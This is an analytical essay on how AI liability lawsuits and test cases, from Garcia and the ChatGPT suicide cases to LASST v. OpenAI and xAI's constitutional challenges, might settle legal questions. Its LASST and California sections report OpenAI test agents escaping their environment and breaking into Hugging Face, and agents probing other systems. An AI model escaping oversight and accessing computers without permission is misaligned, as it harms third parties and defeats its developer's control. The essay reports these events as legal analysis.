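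The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole case. If a chatbot's output is speech, a damages award over what it wrote faces the same constitutional barrier that has defeated many suits over films and video games. The judge agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage". MLex, a legal news service, reported that she expected the company to support its position with evidence before she decided. She also left for later whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death and what Google knew.

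Goldman, a law professor who writes about internet law, thought the ruling was extremely dangerous for the AI industry. In his view, nobody can explain what is wrong with an app's design without discussing what the app says, so design cannot be separated from expression. He also worried that the component theory could make any company that supplies a model liable for other companies' apps. The first objection is strong when the alleged defect is a chatbot's human-like manner, since that manner consists of words. It is weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading a conversation. (Goldman argued that government could not require age checks online, but a month later the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring them on pornography sites.) The first objection has little force against an agent that breaks into a server, because the harm does not depend on anyone reading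 anything.

An appeals court ruling on the speech question could have bound federal trial courts in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. But defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, and the parties settled before the judge reached the merits. In January 2026 she dismissed the case and gave them 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) reported that the settlements also covered suits in Colorado, New York and Texas, and that their terms were secret. Other developers therefore have only one trial judge's preliminary view, which plaintiffs can cite.

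### The ChatGPT cases

The question has since come up in California in Raine v. OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in August 2025 by the parents of a sixteen-year-old who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT. The parents plead strict liability and negligence and treat the chatbot as a consumer product, according to the law firm Anderson Kill. They argue that its lack of effective safeguards was a design defect.

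Other families also sued, and seven plaintiffs asked the courts to group their cases. Their lawyers pointed to a "paucity of appellate authority" on harm from chatbots and warned of inconsistent rulings. In *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court coordinated twelve suits, including Raine, and named one appeal court to review them all. OpenAI supported the request, while Matthew Raine and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the suits, opposed it. The order halted every case and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordinating judge took over. This delayed the Raines, who had sued more than two months before most of the others.

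*Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) reported that the group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so product liability law does not apply. The families reply that the company made deliberate design choices, such as favouring emotional intimacy over safety, and that these are defects like any other.

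Whether software counts as a product affects what a plaintiff has to prove. A family suing OpenAI for negligence must show that the company was careless. Under one of California's tests for a defective design, a plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The state's strict liability rule has also covered bystanders since 1969, so a ruling that software is a product could help bystanders as well as users.

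SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that California courts disagree on whether the features of an online platform are products. It calls a March 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube over addictive design a significant precedent, but the jury found negligence, and its verdict does not bind anyone outside the case, though it does show defendants what a trial might cost them.

Coordination makes a useful answer more likely, because one judge will rule on the product question for all 33 cases and one appeal court will review the ruling. If the families won on appeal in a published opinion, California's trial courts would have to treat chatbots like ChatGPT as products unless another appeal court disagreed, and developers of similar chatbots would have to prepare for strict liability in the state. If the families lost, developers would know only that strict liability did not apply,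 and the families could still argue negligence. A general settlement would leave the law as it stood after Garcia. That is a serious possibility, because OpenAI faces repeated lawsuits and has good reason to avoid a bad precedent.

The result would matter less for a model its developer never sells. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists internal deployment as one of the limits on product liability. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had not released, so classifying ChatGPT as a product would do little to help Hugging Face.

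Suits over violence by ChatGPT users come closer to the liability question, because the people harmed had no relationship with OpenAI. One concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. The company has also raised the First Amendment, which a victim's widow argues cannot shield its conduct. British Columbia makes a related claim that OpenAI could have prevented a school shooting by warning the police. A ruling for the victims would establish that a developer can owe a duty to people who never used its product. If OpenAI wins, developers would have less protection in cases where an AI agent does the damage, because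 there would be no human criminal to blame.

### LASST v. OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of unreleased models without the safeguards it applies to its products. Agents using those models escaped the test environment, and hundreds of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

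On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit relies on California's computer crime statute, which forbids anyone to "knowingly and without permission" access another's computers or cause someone else to do so. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI caused the access, took data and introduced harmful code. To counter the argument that the agents, not the company, did these things, LASST cites section 1714.46, the new rule that removes autonomous action as a defence.

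Two words in that argument will probably cause the most trouble, and the first is "knowingly". Section 1714.46 takes a defence away from OpenAI, but LASST must still prove each element of the offence, and OpenAI says it did not know. LASST points out that some agents' written reasoning described the conduct as "out of scope and unethical". A court could attribute employees' knowledge to the company, but no settled rule does the same for a model's reasoning. It would be safer for LASST to prove what OpenAI's staff knew. It alleges that the company took a compromised internal tool offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, before the break-in. A court might find that staff knew what would probably happen next if they understood why the tool was compromised, but probably not if they thought they were fixing an ordinary fault.

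The other word is "plaintiff". Section 1714.46 applies when someone alleges that AI caused a harm "to the plaintiff", and the servers belonged to Hugging Face. The computer crime statute likewise gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the computer. LASST avoids this problem by suing under the unfair competition law, which requires only a loss of its own. It claims a loss of staff time, alleging that employees "diverted dozens of hours of work" from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public, and that they have given three briefings.

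That follows the theory the California Supreme Court accepted in the Aetna case, though LASST appears to claim fewer hours than the medical association did. The number of hours may matter less than their purpose. OpenAI can argue that an AI safety organisation briefs people about AI accidents anyway, and that the incident only supplied the subject. LASST can answer that the medical association was also doing its ordinary work when it advised doctors, and that it still spent those hours on Aetna's policy instead of something else. The precedent favours LASST here, but Hugging Face would not have had to make this argument.

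Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, told *WIRED* that the group acted because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was doing nothing, and that there were "structural reasons" for this. One evident reason is that a company that hosts AI models does business with the developers whose agents might attack it. OpenAI, for example, has published models on Hugging Face. Such a company may value a payment or a promise of better security more than a ruling. Hugging Face keeps its own claim, since LASST did not sue on its behalf.

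LASST seeks no damages. It wants an order forbidding OpenAI to access computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and its legal fees, which it would have to claim under a separate California statute on suits in the public interest. LASST has no money claim to settle and no separate client who might accept an offer, so it can hold out for a ruling. A judge decides unfair competition claims without a jury, so a trial should also produce written reasons. The drawback is that OpenAI can say the danger has passed, and if a judge believes the company has fixed the problem, there may be nothing left to order. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the breach "a serious incident" to which the company had responded with "a series of actions", and called the suit "completely without merit". LASST points to later disclosures of agents probing other targets, including government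 websites.

A win on appeal would establish that any developer doing business in California can breach a criminal statute when its agents break into systems, and that advocacy groups can enforce that statute. A loss on standing would decide nothing about agents. A loss on the "knowingly" requirement would establish that a developer does not break this law by losing control of a model, so victims would have to rely on negligence instead. A settlement would bind only OpenAI. None of these outcomes would decide whether OpenAI owes Hugging Face compensation, which is the most direct form of the liability question.

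### The state attorneys general

California's Attorney General can sue more easily, because a state official enforcing the unfair competition law does not have to show a loss. On 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI in the same court. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's decision to test models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with exploitable flaws. The state also alleges that the company missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and that its public assurances about secure testing and constant oversight were misleading.

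This argument avoids the difficulty over "knowingly". The state has to show that OpenAI's way of running tests was unlawful, unfair or deceptive, but not that anyone at the company knew about a particular break-in. Neither of the state's claims depends on the release of a model, so a developer that had no obligations under the EU's rules because it kept a model in-house could still face a similar claim in California.

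The second claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets the state stop conduct that harms a whole community. It has a mixed record against modern industries. California's Court of Appeal upheld a nuisance judgment against lead paint manufacturers in 2017, partly because they had promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing of the hazard, and the companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to extend the doctrine to opioid marketing. The lead paint case supports California's argument about knowledge, because OpenAI had warned for years about AI-powered cyberattacks. It gives less support on scale, because lead paint was in a great many homes, while each agent attack hit a particular victim. California responds that anyone with an internet connection is exposed, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during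 testing.

The caption cites the unfair competition law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53, although only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53. The omission fits the emergency-services official's opinion that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, though prosecutors may have preferred broader laws. SB 53 could still enter the case, because the unfair competition claim can be based on a violation of it. Four nonprofits that sued in November also rely on the unfair competition law. No plaintiff appears to have asked a judge to decide what "critical safety incident" means, so the disclosure question remains untested.

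The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and that it refused to describe every incident it knew of. A subpoena can require a developer to disclose an escape that hurts nobody, which SB 53's loss-of-control clause does not cover. If a court enforces these subpoenas, other developers will know that the Attorney General can obtain information about incidents below the reporting threshold.

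A win for California could give the industry its first detailed court ruling on what counts as careless testing, and an abatement order might spell out the monitoring and isolation that the court expects. The order would not bind other developers, but they would be foolish to do less. If OpenAI won, its rivals could rely on the result only to a limited extent, since it would depend on OpenAI's own conduct and the legislature could change the law. A settlement would probably be more useful here than in Garcia, because California usually asks a court to enter such agreements as public judgments. Competitors would then at least learn what the Attorney General was willing to accept.

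Nine other states are suing OpenAI on narrower grounds. Florida sued first, in June 2026, using its Department of Legal Affairs' powers to police deceptive and unfair trade practices. Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits on 14 October, with the same outside counsel and long passages of identical text. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the main charge was that OpenAI had called its products safe when they were harmful, particularly to children. The suits also raise the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa's includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

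Wins in these cases would mostly establish what a developer may claim about its products. Iowa's count is the exception, since it could yield a ruling on testing in a state that has no frontier AI statute. Courts in nine states could also reach different answers, which is roughly what companies fear from state regulation. But the eight suits resemble the states' earlier claims against Meta, which ended in a large settlement in August, and may also end in settlement.

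### Asking a court to stop development

On 28 September Florida sought a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. The state filed the motion in Highlands County, according to WLRN's *Uthmeier seeks halt to OpenAI development* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

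The motion could lead to an appeal sooner than any of the damages claims. Florida lets parties appeal immediately from an order granting or refusing an injunction, whereas a family seeking compensation generally has to wait for a final judgment. The obstacle to an injunction is that Florida's claims concern misleading consumers, and a judge can remedy deception by ordering a company to stop making the false statement. To halt research, most of which takes place in another state, the judge would have to find that no milder order would protect Floridians.

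On 12 November, four nonprofits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco, asking the court to bar more capable systems. LASST is among their lawyers. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites incidents involving several companies' agents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an intrusion into an Australian government health database. Much of the rest consists of the defendants' own warnings. The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes very badly at about 25 percent, and they cite a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".

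This is clever pleading, because a company that has predicted a disaster cannot easily call it unforeseeable. But the case will probably be decided on other issues. Each plaintiff must show a loss of its own, although one plaintiff with standing may be enough for the suit to proceed, as the geneticist Harry Ostrer was in the gene patent case. California courts can also decline to apply the unfair competition law where an order would require them to do a regulator's job or set complex economic policy, and deciding how capable an AI model is allowed to be seems to involve both. The defendants can also argue that the legislature considered catastrophic risk when it passed SB 53 and chose disclosure over prohibition. That argument is weaker than it sounds, because the state's Supreme Court has held that a statute protects conduct from the unfair competition law only if it actually permits the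 conduct or bars the claim, not if it merely fails to prohibit the conduct.

An order would bind only the five groups, and the defendants would surely object that every other developer, including those abroad, could continue. A dismissal on standing or on the limits of a court's role would not establish that frontier development is safe or lawful. It could still hurt later plaintiffs if an appeal court ruled broadly, for example that no court may restrain AI development before harm occurs. Such a ruling would make it harder to defend LASST's request that OpenAI keep its agents out of other people's computers, even though a judge could grant that request without deciding anything about the future of AI. A joint settlement seems unlikely, because an agreement among five competitors to limit their products would raise antitrust problems.

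### Whether lawsuits keep risks hidden

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the 2024 analysis of tort law and frontier AI with van der Merwe, doubts that lawsuits are enough on their own. He thinks negligence is the best available basis for AI liability and wants courts to strengthen it. For example, if a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, he would let the victim's claim reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness. But he also argues that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands well. Because society relies on developers to find those risks, he calls liability by itself "in certain respects perverse" and wants regulation that checks their investigations in advance.

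The lawsuits give this considerable support. LASST sued 34 days after OpenAI and METR, an independent evaluator, published their reports on the Hugging Face breach, and drew much of its account from them. California quotes OpenAI's admission about losing control of its agents. The nonprofits built their introduction from executives' candid remarks. In Garcia, the judge treated Google's alleged research into its model's dangers as a sign of guilty knowledge, and a company that had never done the research would have been safer on that point. If California's account of the subpoenas is right, OpenAI is now behaving as Ramakrishnan would predict.

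Something similar may have happened in social media. In 2025 current and former Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had screened and sometimes blocked research into children's safety in virtual reality, after leaked internal studies had caused the company years of trouble. Meta denied the allegations.

A reasonable reply is that ignorance is also a risk for a defendant. Courts deciding negligence cases consider what a careful developer would have known, and California faults OpenAI in its complaint for failing to notice its escaped agents. A company that monitors less may create fewer awkward documents, but it will look worse when an accident comes to light. Securities law also gives companies a reason to disclose risks. Anthropic warned investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. The nonprofits put the warning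 in their complaint two days later, but Anthropic would also have taken a legal risk by leaving it out.

These pressures work best for accidents that outsiders can see. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, so OpenAI had little chance of keeping quiet. But if an agent escapes without doing visible damage, or a model shows a worrying tendency in a voluntary test, a plaintiff may never find out. Ramakrishnan's argument is most convincing for incidents like these, but the effect is hard to measure because an investigation that never took place leaves no record. These cases don't show how much more OpenAI would have published if nobody could sue.

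Courts could reduce the problem without giving up liability. California already bars plaintiffs from using a company's repairs after an accident to prove negligence, so that fear of a lawsuit does not deter repairs. But the rule does not clearly protect the investigation that led to them. Federal aviation law goes further by barring parties in damages suits from using the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can still prove the same facts in other ways. SB 53 exempts incident reports from public records requests but has no comparable rule on evidence.

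## Lawsuits against AI laws

AI developers also sue, usually to challenge a law before a state has enforced it against them. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has done this in California, Colorado and Minnesota. Its suits are about whether an AI law is valid, and they have done much less to clarify what a valid law requires.

### From complaint to injunction

To bring a pre-enforcement challenge in federal court, a company sues the official who would enforce the law, usually the attorney general, because the state itself is generally immune from suit. The company has to show a credible threat of enforcement, as the Susan B. Anthony List did in Ohio. It then asks for a preliminary injunction, which stops the official from enforcing the law while the case continues. Under Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council (2008), it must show that it is likely to win, that it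 is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships favours it and that the injunction would serve the public interest. In free-speech cases, the likelihood of winning tends to decide whether the court grants the injunction, because courts treat even a brief loss of free speech as irreparable harm.

The judge usually rules within a few months, on written evidence and without a trial. The loser can appeal immediately, and the appeal court reviews the judge's prediction and sends the case back. A final judgment may be years away.

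Companies and states can rarely wait that long. A developer has to decide by the law's start date whether to comply, and it cannot undo the publication of a trade secret. If the judge refuses the injunction, most companies will comply and have less to gain from a victory years later. If the judge grants it, the state may prefer to amend or abandon the law.

### The training-data law

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires anyone who offers Californians a generative AI system to publish a "high-level summary" of its training data, covering twelve topics such as where the datasets came from, how large they are and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. The law has no size threshold and covers systems released since January 2022.

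xAI sued three days before the law took effect. One of its arguments rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property, and xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that the outcome depends on whether the owner could reasonably expect confidentiality when it developed the information. The law's reach back to older models helps xAI here. But the claim fails if a lawful summary need not reveal anything valuable, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general ones without apparent difficulty. xAI has posted one too. It replies that even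 a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect.

xAI also argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling it to speak, and that the law is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused an injunction. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection than political speech, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Yet he also saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", a phrase quoted in MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). A possibility was not enough, because the test requires likely success. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and eight other western states, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not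 published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The duty to publish remains in force meanwhile.

### How strictly courts review compelled speech

The appeal depends largely on which First Amendment test the judges choose. The most lenient test comes from Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio discipline him for the omission. Under the ruling, a state may require a business to include factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Lower courts have since accepted other purposes for these requirements, such as informing consumers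 about health.

Intermediate scrutiny, which Bernal applied, requires a law to directly advance a substantial public interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Few laws survive strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a law tightly fitted to it.

In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied the strict test to AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, misinformation and similar categories. The trial judge had upheld the law under Zauderer. A unanimous panel reversed, holding that a company's view of what counts as hate speech is an opinion on a contested subject, and that writing this opinion into a moderation policy does not make it commercial speech. Otherwise, the judges wrote in a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy reproduces, "basically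 any compelled disclosure by any business about its activities" would receive weaker protection. The panel decided only that X was likely to win, but in 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce those reporting provisions.

The same court ruled the other way in 2025, when it upheld an Oregon law that makes drug manufacturers report and explain price increases. So the Ninth Circuit has to decide whether a training-data summary is more like a drug price report or a hate speech policy. The drug price report seems much closer, since the size and source of a dataset are facts about a product. xAI points out that legislators wanted the summaries to help expose bias, a politically charged subject, but Sokhansanj notes that the statute does not require developers to report on bias. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a supporting brief from a free-speech organisation, argues for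 relaxed review of laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products.

xAI is also asking for a change in the doctrine itself. It wants courts to confine Zauderer to deceptive advertising, or to speech that proposes a sale. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that if the court applied strict scrutiny and struck down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, whereas a win on trade secrets or vagueness would threaten fewer of them. That seems right. It would be strange, though, for a panel to go so far when it could rule for xAI on narrower grounds.

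### Consequences for SB 53

SB 53 is less vulnerable than AB 2013 to the trade-secret argument because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. The compelled-speech argument is stronger against SB 53's published framework than against its reports of critical safety incidents. In the framework, a developer has to explain how it judges catastrophic risk and decides that its safeguards are good enough. The incident reports are brief, confidential and close to the factual reporting that companies in many industries already do.

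A challenger would probably cite NetChoice v. Bonta (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit blocked part of California's children's online safety code. The code required businesses to assess in writing whether their services might expose children to harmful material. The court thought this forced them to give opinions on a controversial subject and made them act as censors for the state. California could answer that SB 53 concerns what a developer's own product can do, such as help build a weapon or escape control, and that developers choose their own standards. This answer is strong for escapes and cyberattacks but a little weaker for weapons advice, because advice consists of words.

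Challengers also have to decide how much of a law to attack. A facial challenge asks a court to strike down a law in all its applications, while an as-applied challenge concerns only the law's effect on a particular plaintiff. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a trade association brought facial challenges to Florida and Texas laws restricting how social media platforms moderate posts. The Supreme Court set aside both appeal rulings because the lower courts had looked mainly at feeds like Facebook's and barely considered how the laws affected email, payment services or direct messages. In a facial challenge on free-speech grounds, a court must determine everything the law covers and which applications are unconstitutional, and it can strike down the whole law only if those are substantial compared with the legitimate ones.

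Moody makes SB 53 hard to challenge as a whole, because a developer would have to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its constitutional ones, such as requiring plain incident reports. In the children's code case, the Ninth Circuit kept the injunction against the risk assessments, which it thought invalid for every business they covered, but threw out most of the rest of the injunction because the trial judge had not made this comparison. A developer would do better to challenge only the framework duty, or one paragraph that the state had told it to add.

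### A ban on hold in Minnesota

Minnesota's law forbids the owners of websites and software to let users "nudify" people, meaning to generate realistic images of intimate body parts that a real photograph does not show. Penalties reach $500,000. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it restricts free speech too broadly. The company says it already bans such images and has sued users who evade its controls. It says it is still at risk because a platform can be liable even if it neither knew of nor intended the result (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). Minnesota disputes that xAI has standing to sue.

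Judge Donovan Frank refused an injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law, that it had not shown irreparable harm and that the public interest favoured the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that on 2 October the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during the appeal, in a one-sentence order that gave no reasons.

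By October, two courts had ruled on the ban, but neither had explained whether it was constitutional. The pause may not protect other companies. xAI had asked the trial court to bar enforcement against xAI, and since Trump v. CASA (2025) federal courts generally may not issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. A maker of nudification apps that relied on headlines about a blocked law would be taking a serious risk.

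### A delay by agreement in Colorado

A lawsuit can change the rules without a contested ruling, as happened in Colorado. The state's AI Act of 2024 required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to guard against algorithmic discrimination, and was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April, alleging violations of free speech and equal protection. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and the Attorney General. xAI would delay its full injunction motion until the state adopted final rules, and the state would not penalise anything that happened up to 14 days after the court's decision on that motion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

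On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which drops the "high-risk" framework and focuses on transparency and consumer rights when automated tools influence important decisions. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that this may make some or all of xAI's claims moot. The suit was probably not the only cause, since legislators had been trying to amend the Act before xAI sued. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the case delays it, and the Attorney General scheduled a 26 October hearing on its rules. The replacement gave employers more time but left unresolved whether a state may require developers to prevent discriminatory outcomes.

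### The AI Litigation Task Force

The federal government can also challenge state laws in court. Under the December 2025 executive order, the Attorney General set up an AI Litigation Task Force to do this in a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. The order names two main grounds for these challenges, that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal rules preempt it. It also allows challenges to laws the Justice Department considers unlawful for any other reason. The Commerce Department was supposed to identify "onerous" state laws and refer them to the Task Force by 11 March.

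The results so far are modest. On 24 April the Justice Department joined xAI's Colorado case. This was apparently the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado's law was the only state law the order named. The department argued that the Act violated equal protection by making developers discriminate by race, sex and religion, a theory that has little bearing on safety laws. The department's announcement did not mention the Task Force, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In Minnesota the department filed a statement in August warning that heavy state rules could slow the industry, but it took no side on the injunction. The department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or New York's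 RAISE Act.

A suit against either law would be hard to win on the order's two main grounds, preemption and interstate commerce. Preemption requires a federal law that conflicts with the state's or occupies the field, and Congress has passed no general AI statute. The commerce argument became weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross upheld a California rule on pork sold in the state even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. Free speech may be a more promising ground, so the department has a reason to watch xAI's appeal.

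### A valid rule can still be unclear

If the Ninth Circuit rules for California, developers will know that the state can probably demand a summary of training data, but not how detailed the summary has to be. Popular AI describes an OpenAI disclosure that groups data from all its systems into a few broad sources and dates the start of collection to around 2018. By January, the Attorney General had issued no guidance on whether such a disclosure is enough. At the November argument, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends.

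Both sides' incentives make these suits less likely to produce a useful answer about what a law requires. A company that wants to strike down a law has reason to read it as broadly as possible, and the state defends the law by reading it narrowly. In a later enforcement case they would swap positions. California's lawyers have told the court that AB 2013 calls only for high-level descriptions, and a developer accused of publishing too little could cite that in its defense. This makes the law clearer, though a statement in a brief does not bind a court.

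Vagueness claims are especially poor at clarifying a statute. If a developer argued that "loss of control" in SB 53 was too vague to enforce and won, the court would strike the phrase without settling what it meant. If the developer lost, the court would probably have found that the phrase has an understandable core, which does not help with a doubtful case like the Hugging Face break-in. The Ninth Circuit can seek a binding reading by asking the California Supreme Court what a state statute means. The California court may agree to answer if the answer could decide the case and no precedent controls the question. The procedure adds months, and xAI has little reason to want it, since a modest official reading of AB 2013 would weaken its claims.

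## Test cases arranged by regulators or written into statutes

xAI and the states it sues gain little from a modest, settled reading of an AI law. Where both sides do want the law settled, a regulator can agree the questions, the facts and the timetable with its opponents before it files the suit. A legislature can also help by writing a fast route to the highest court into a statute. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how insurers treat their customers, arranged a case of the first kind during the Covid-19 pandemic.

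### FCA v Arch

When the UK government closed businesses in March 2020, many owners claimed on business interruption insurance, which replaces lost income. Most policies paid only after physical damage to the property. Some also covered an outbreak of disease nearby, or an official order that kept people out of the premises, but insurers rejected many claims under those policies too. On 1 May the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced that it would ask the High Court to decide what those policies covered.

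The FCA asked 56 insurers for their policies and how they planned to handle claims. Some then agreed to pay under wordings they had previously disputed. It reviewed more than 500 policies, read over 1,200 submissions from policyholders and brokers, and picked 17 wordings that raised most of the arguable issues. Sixteen insurers used at least one of them, and the FCA asked eight to take part, to keep the number of parties in court as low as possible. The sample later grew to 21 wordings. Burke (2023), in *A contemporaneous evaluation of the degree of success of the Financial Markets*, writes that half of the sixteen turned the FCA down, but the FCA's announcement shows it invited only eight.

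The two sides then signed the FCA's *Business Interruption Insurance Test Case Framework Agreement* (2020). It provided for "agreed facts", such as the dates of government measures, and "assumed facts", which were invented but typical situations, such as a business that closed partly or entirely. The court could therefore give answers that fitted many businesses without investigating any one of them.

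The agreement also dealt with settlement, which ended Garcia's case against Character.AI before a binding ruling. If an insurer settled with its customers over one of the sample wordings, the parties would look for a replacement, from an outside insurer if necessary. If they found none, the settling insurer had to continue with the case. Each side paid its own costs and promised to seek a fast appeal. The FCA said it would judge an insurer's earlier refusals by the circumstances at the time, and that settlements made before the judgment could stand. This made it much less risky for an insurer to take part and lose.

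The case took a little over seven months from filing to the Supreme Court's judgment, partly because the High Court allowed a "leapfrog" appeal that skipped the Court of Appeal.

| Stage | Date | Time since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| FCA announces its plan | 1 May 2020 | |
| FCA files the claim | 9 June 2020 | 39 days |
| Trial begins | 20 July 2020 | 41 days |
| High Court judgment | 15 September 2020 | 57 days |
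| Supreme Court hearing begins | 16 November 2020 | 62 days |
| Supreme Court judgment | 15 January 2021 | 60 days |

The hardest question was causation. Insurers argued that the government would have closed the whole country whether or not anyone near a particular café had Covid, so the local cases had not caused the café's losses. They relied on a 2010 ruling that reduced a New Orleans hotel's payout for hurricane damage because the hurricanes had also devastated the surrounding city. The Supreme Court overruled that decision and held that every case of the disease before a restriction was an equal cause of it. Burke notes that the two justices who gave the main judgment had ruled the other way in the hotel's dispute, one as the judge and the other as an arbitrator. Herbert Smith Freehills' *Supreme Court judgment handed down in COVID-19 business interruption insurance test case*, from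 the FCA's solicitors, records that the Court dismissed all the insurers' appeals and allowed the FCA's four, two of them with qualifications.

### How far the answer reached

In July 2020 insurers listed the policies that the case might affect, which covered about 370,000 policyholders, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance* page. After the judgment, a new list of policies that could in principle pay out covered just over 200,000. By March 2023 insurers had accepted only 43,027 claims and paid £1.41 billion in final settlements, plus £295 million in interim payments on unsettled claims, according to the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023). A policy could be on the list even if its holder had no valid claim or never made one, so the difference is not a measure of failure.

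A Supreme Court ruling binds the lower courts in every later case, whichever insurer is the defendant, so Burke's claim that a court using this procedure cannot give guidance about insurers that stay out of the case is too strong. But the market had about 700 types of policy, which left plenty of room to argue that a different wording led to a different result. Burke also objects that the courts heard nothing from the people whose businesses had suffered. Two policyholder groups did join the case, and one brought its own appeal, but they made legal arguments and did not give evidence about their losses.

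The test case did not decide how much each insurer owed, which led to years of further litigation. Insurers deducted about £1 billion from payouts because the government's furlough scheme had covered part of their customers' wage bills, according to 3VB's *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* (2026). Policyholders challenged the deductions, and in *Bath Racecourse Company Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe* (2026) the UK Supreme Court ruled for the insurers, more than five years after the test case. The earlier ruling still helped resolve the dispute. The policyholders argued that furlough money was irrelevant because they would have received it anyway, and the Court replied that it had rejected this kind of reasoning about causation in 2021, when doing so favoured policyholders.

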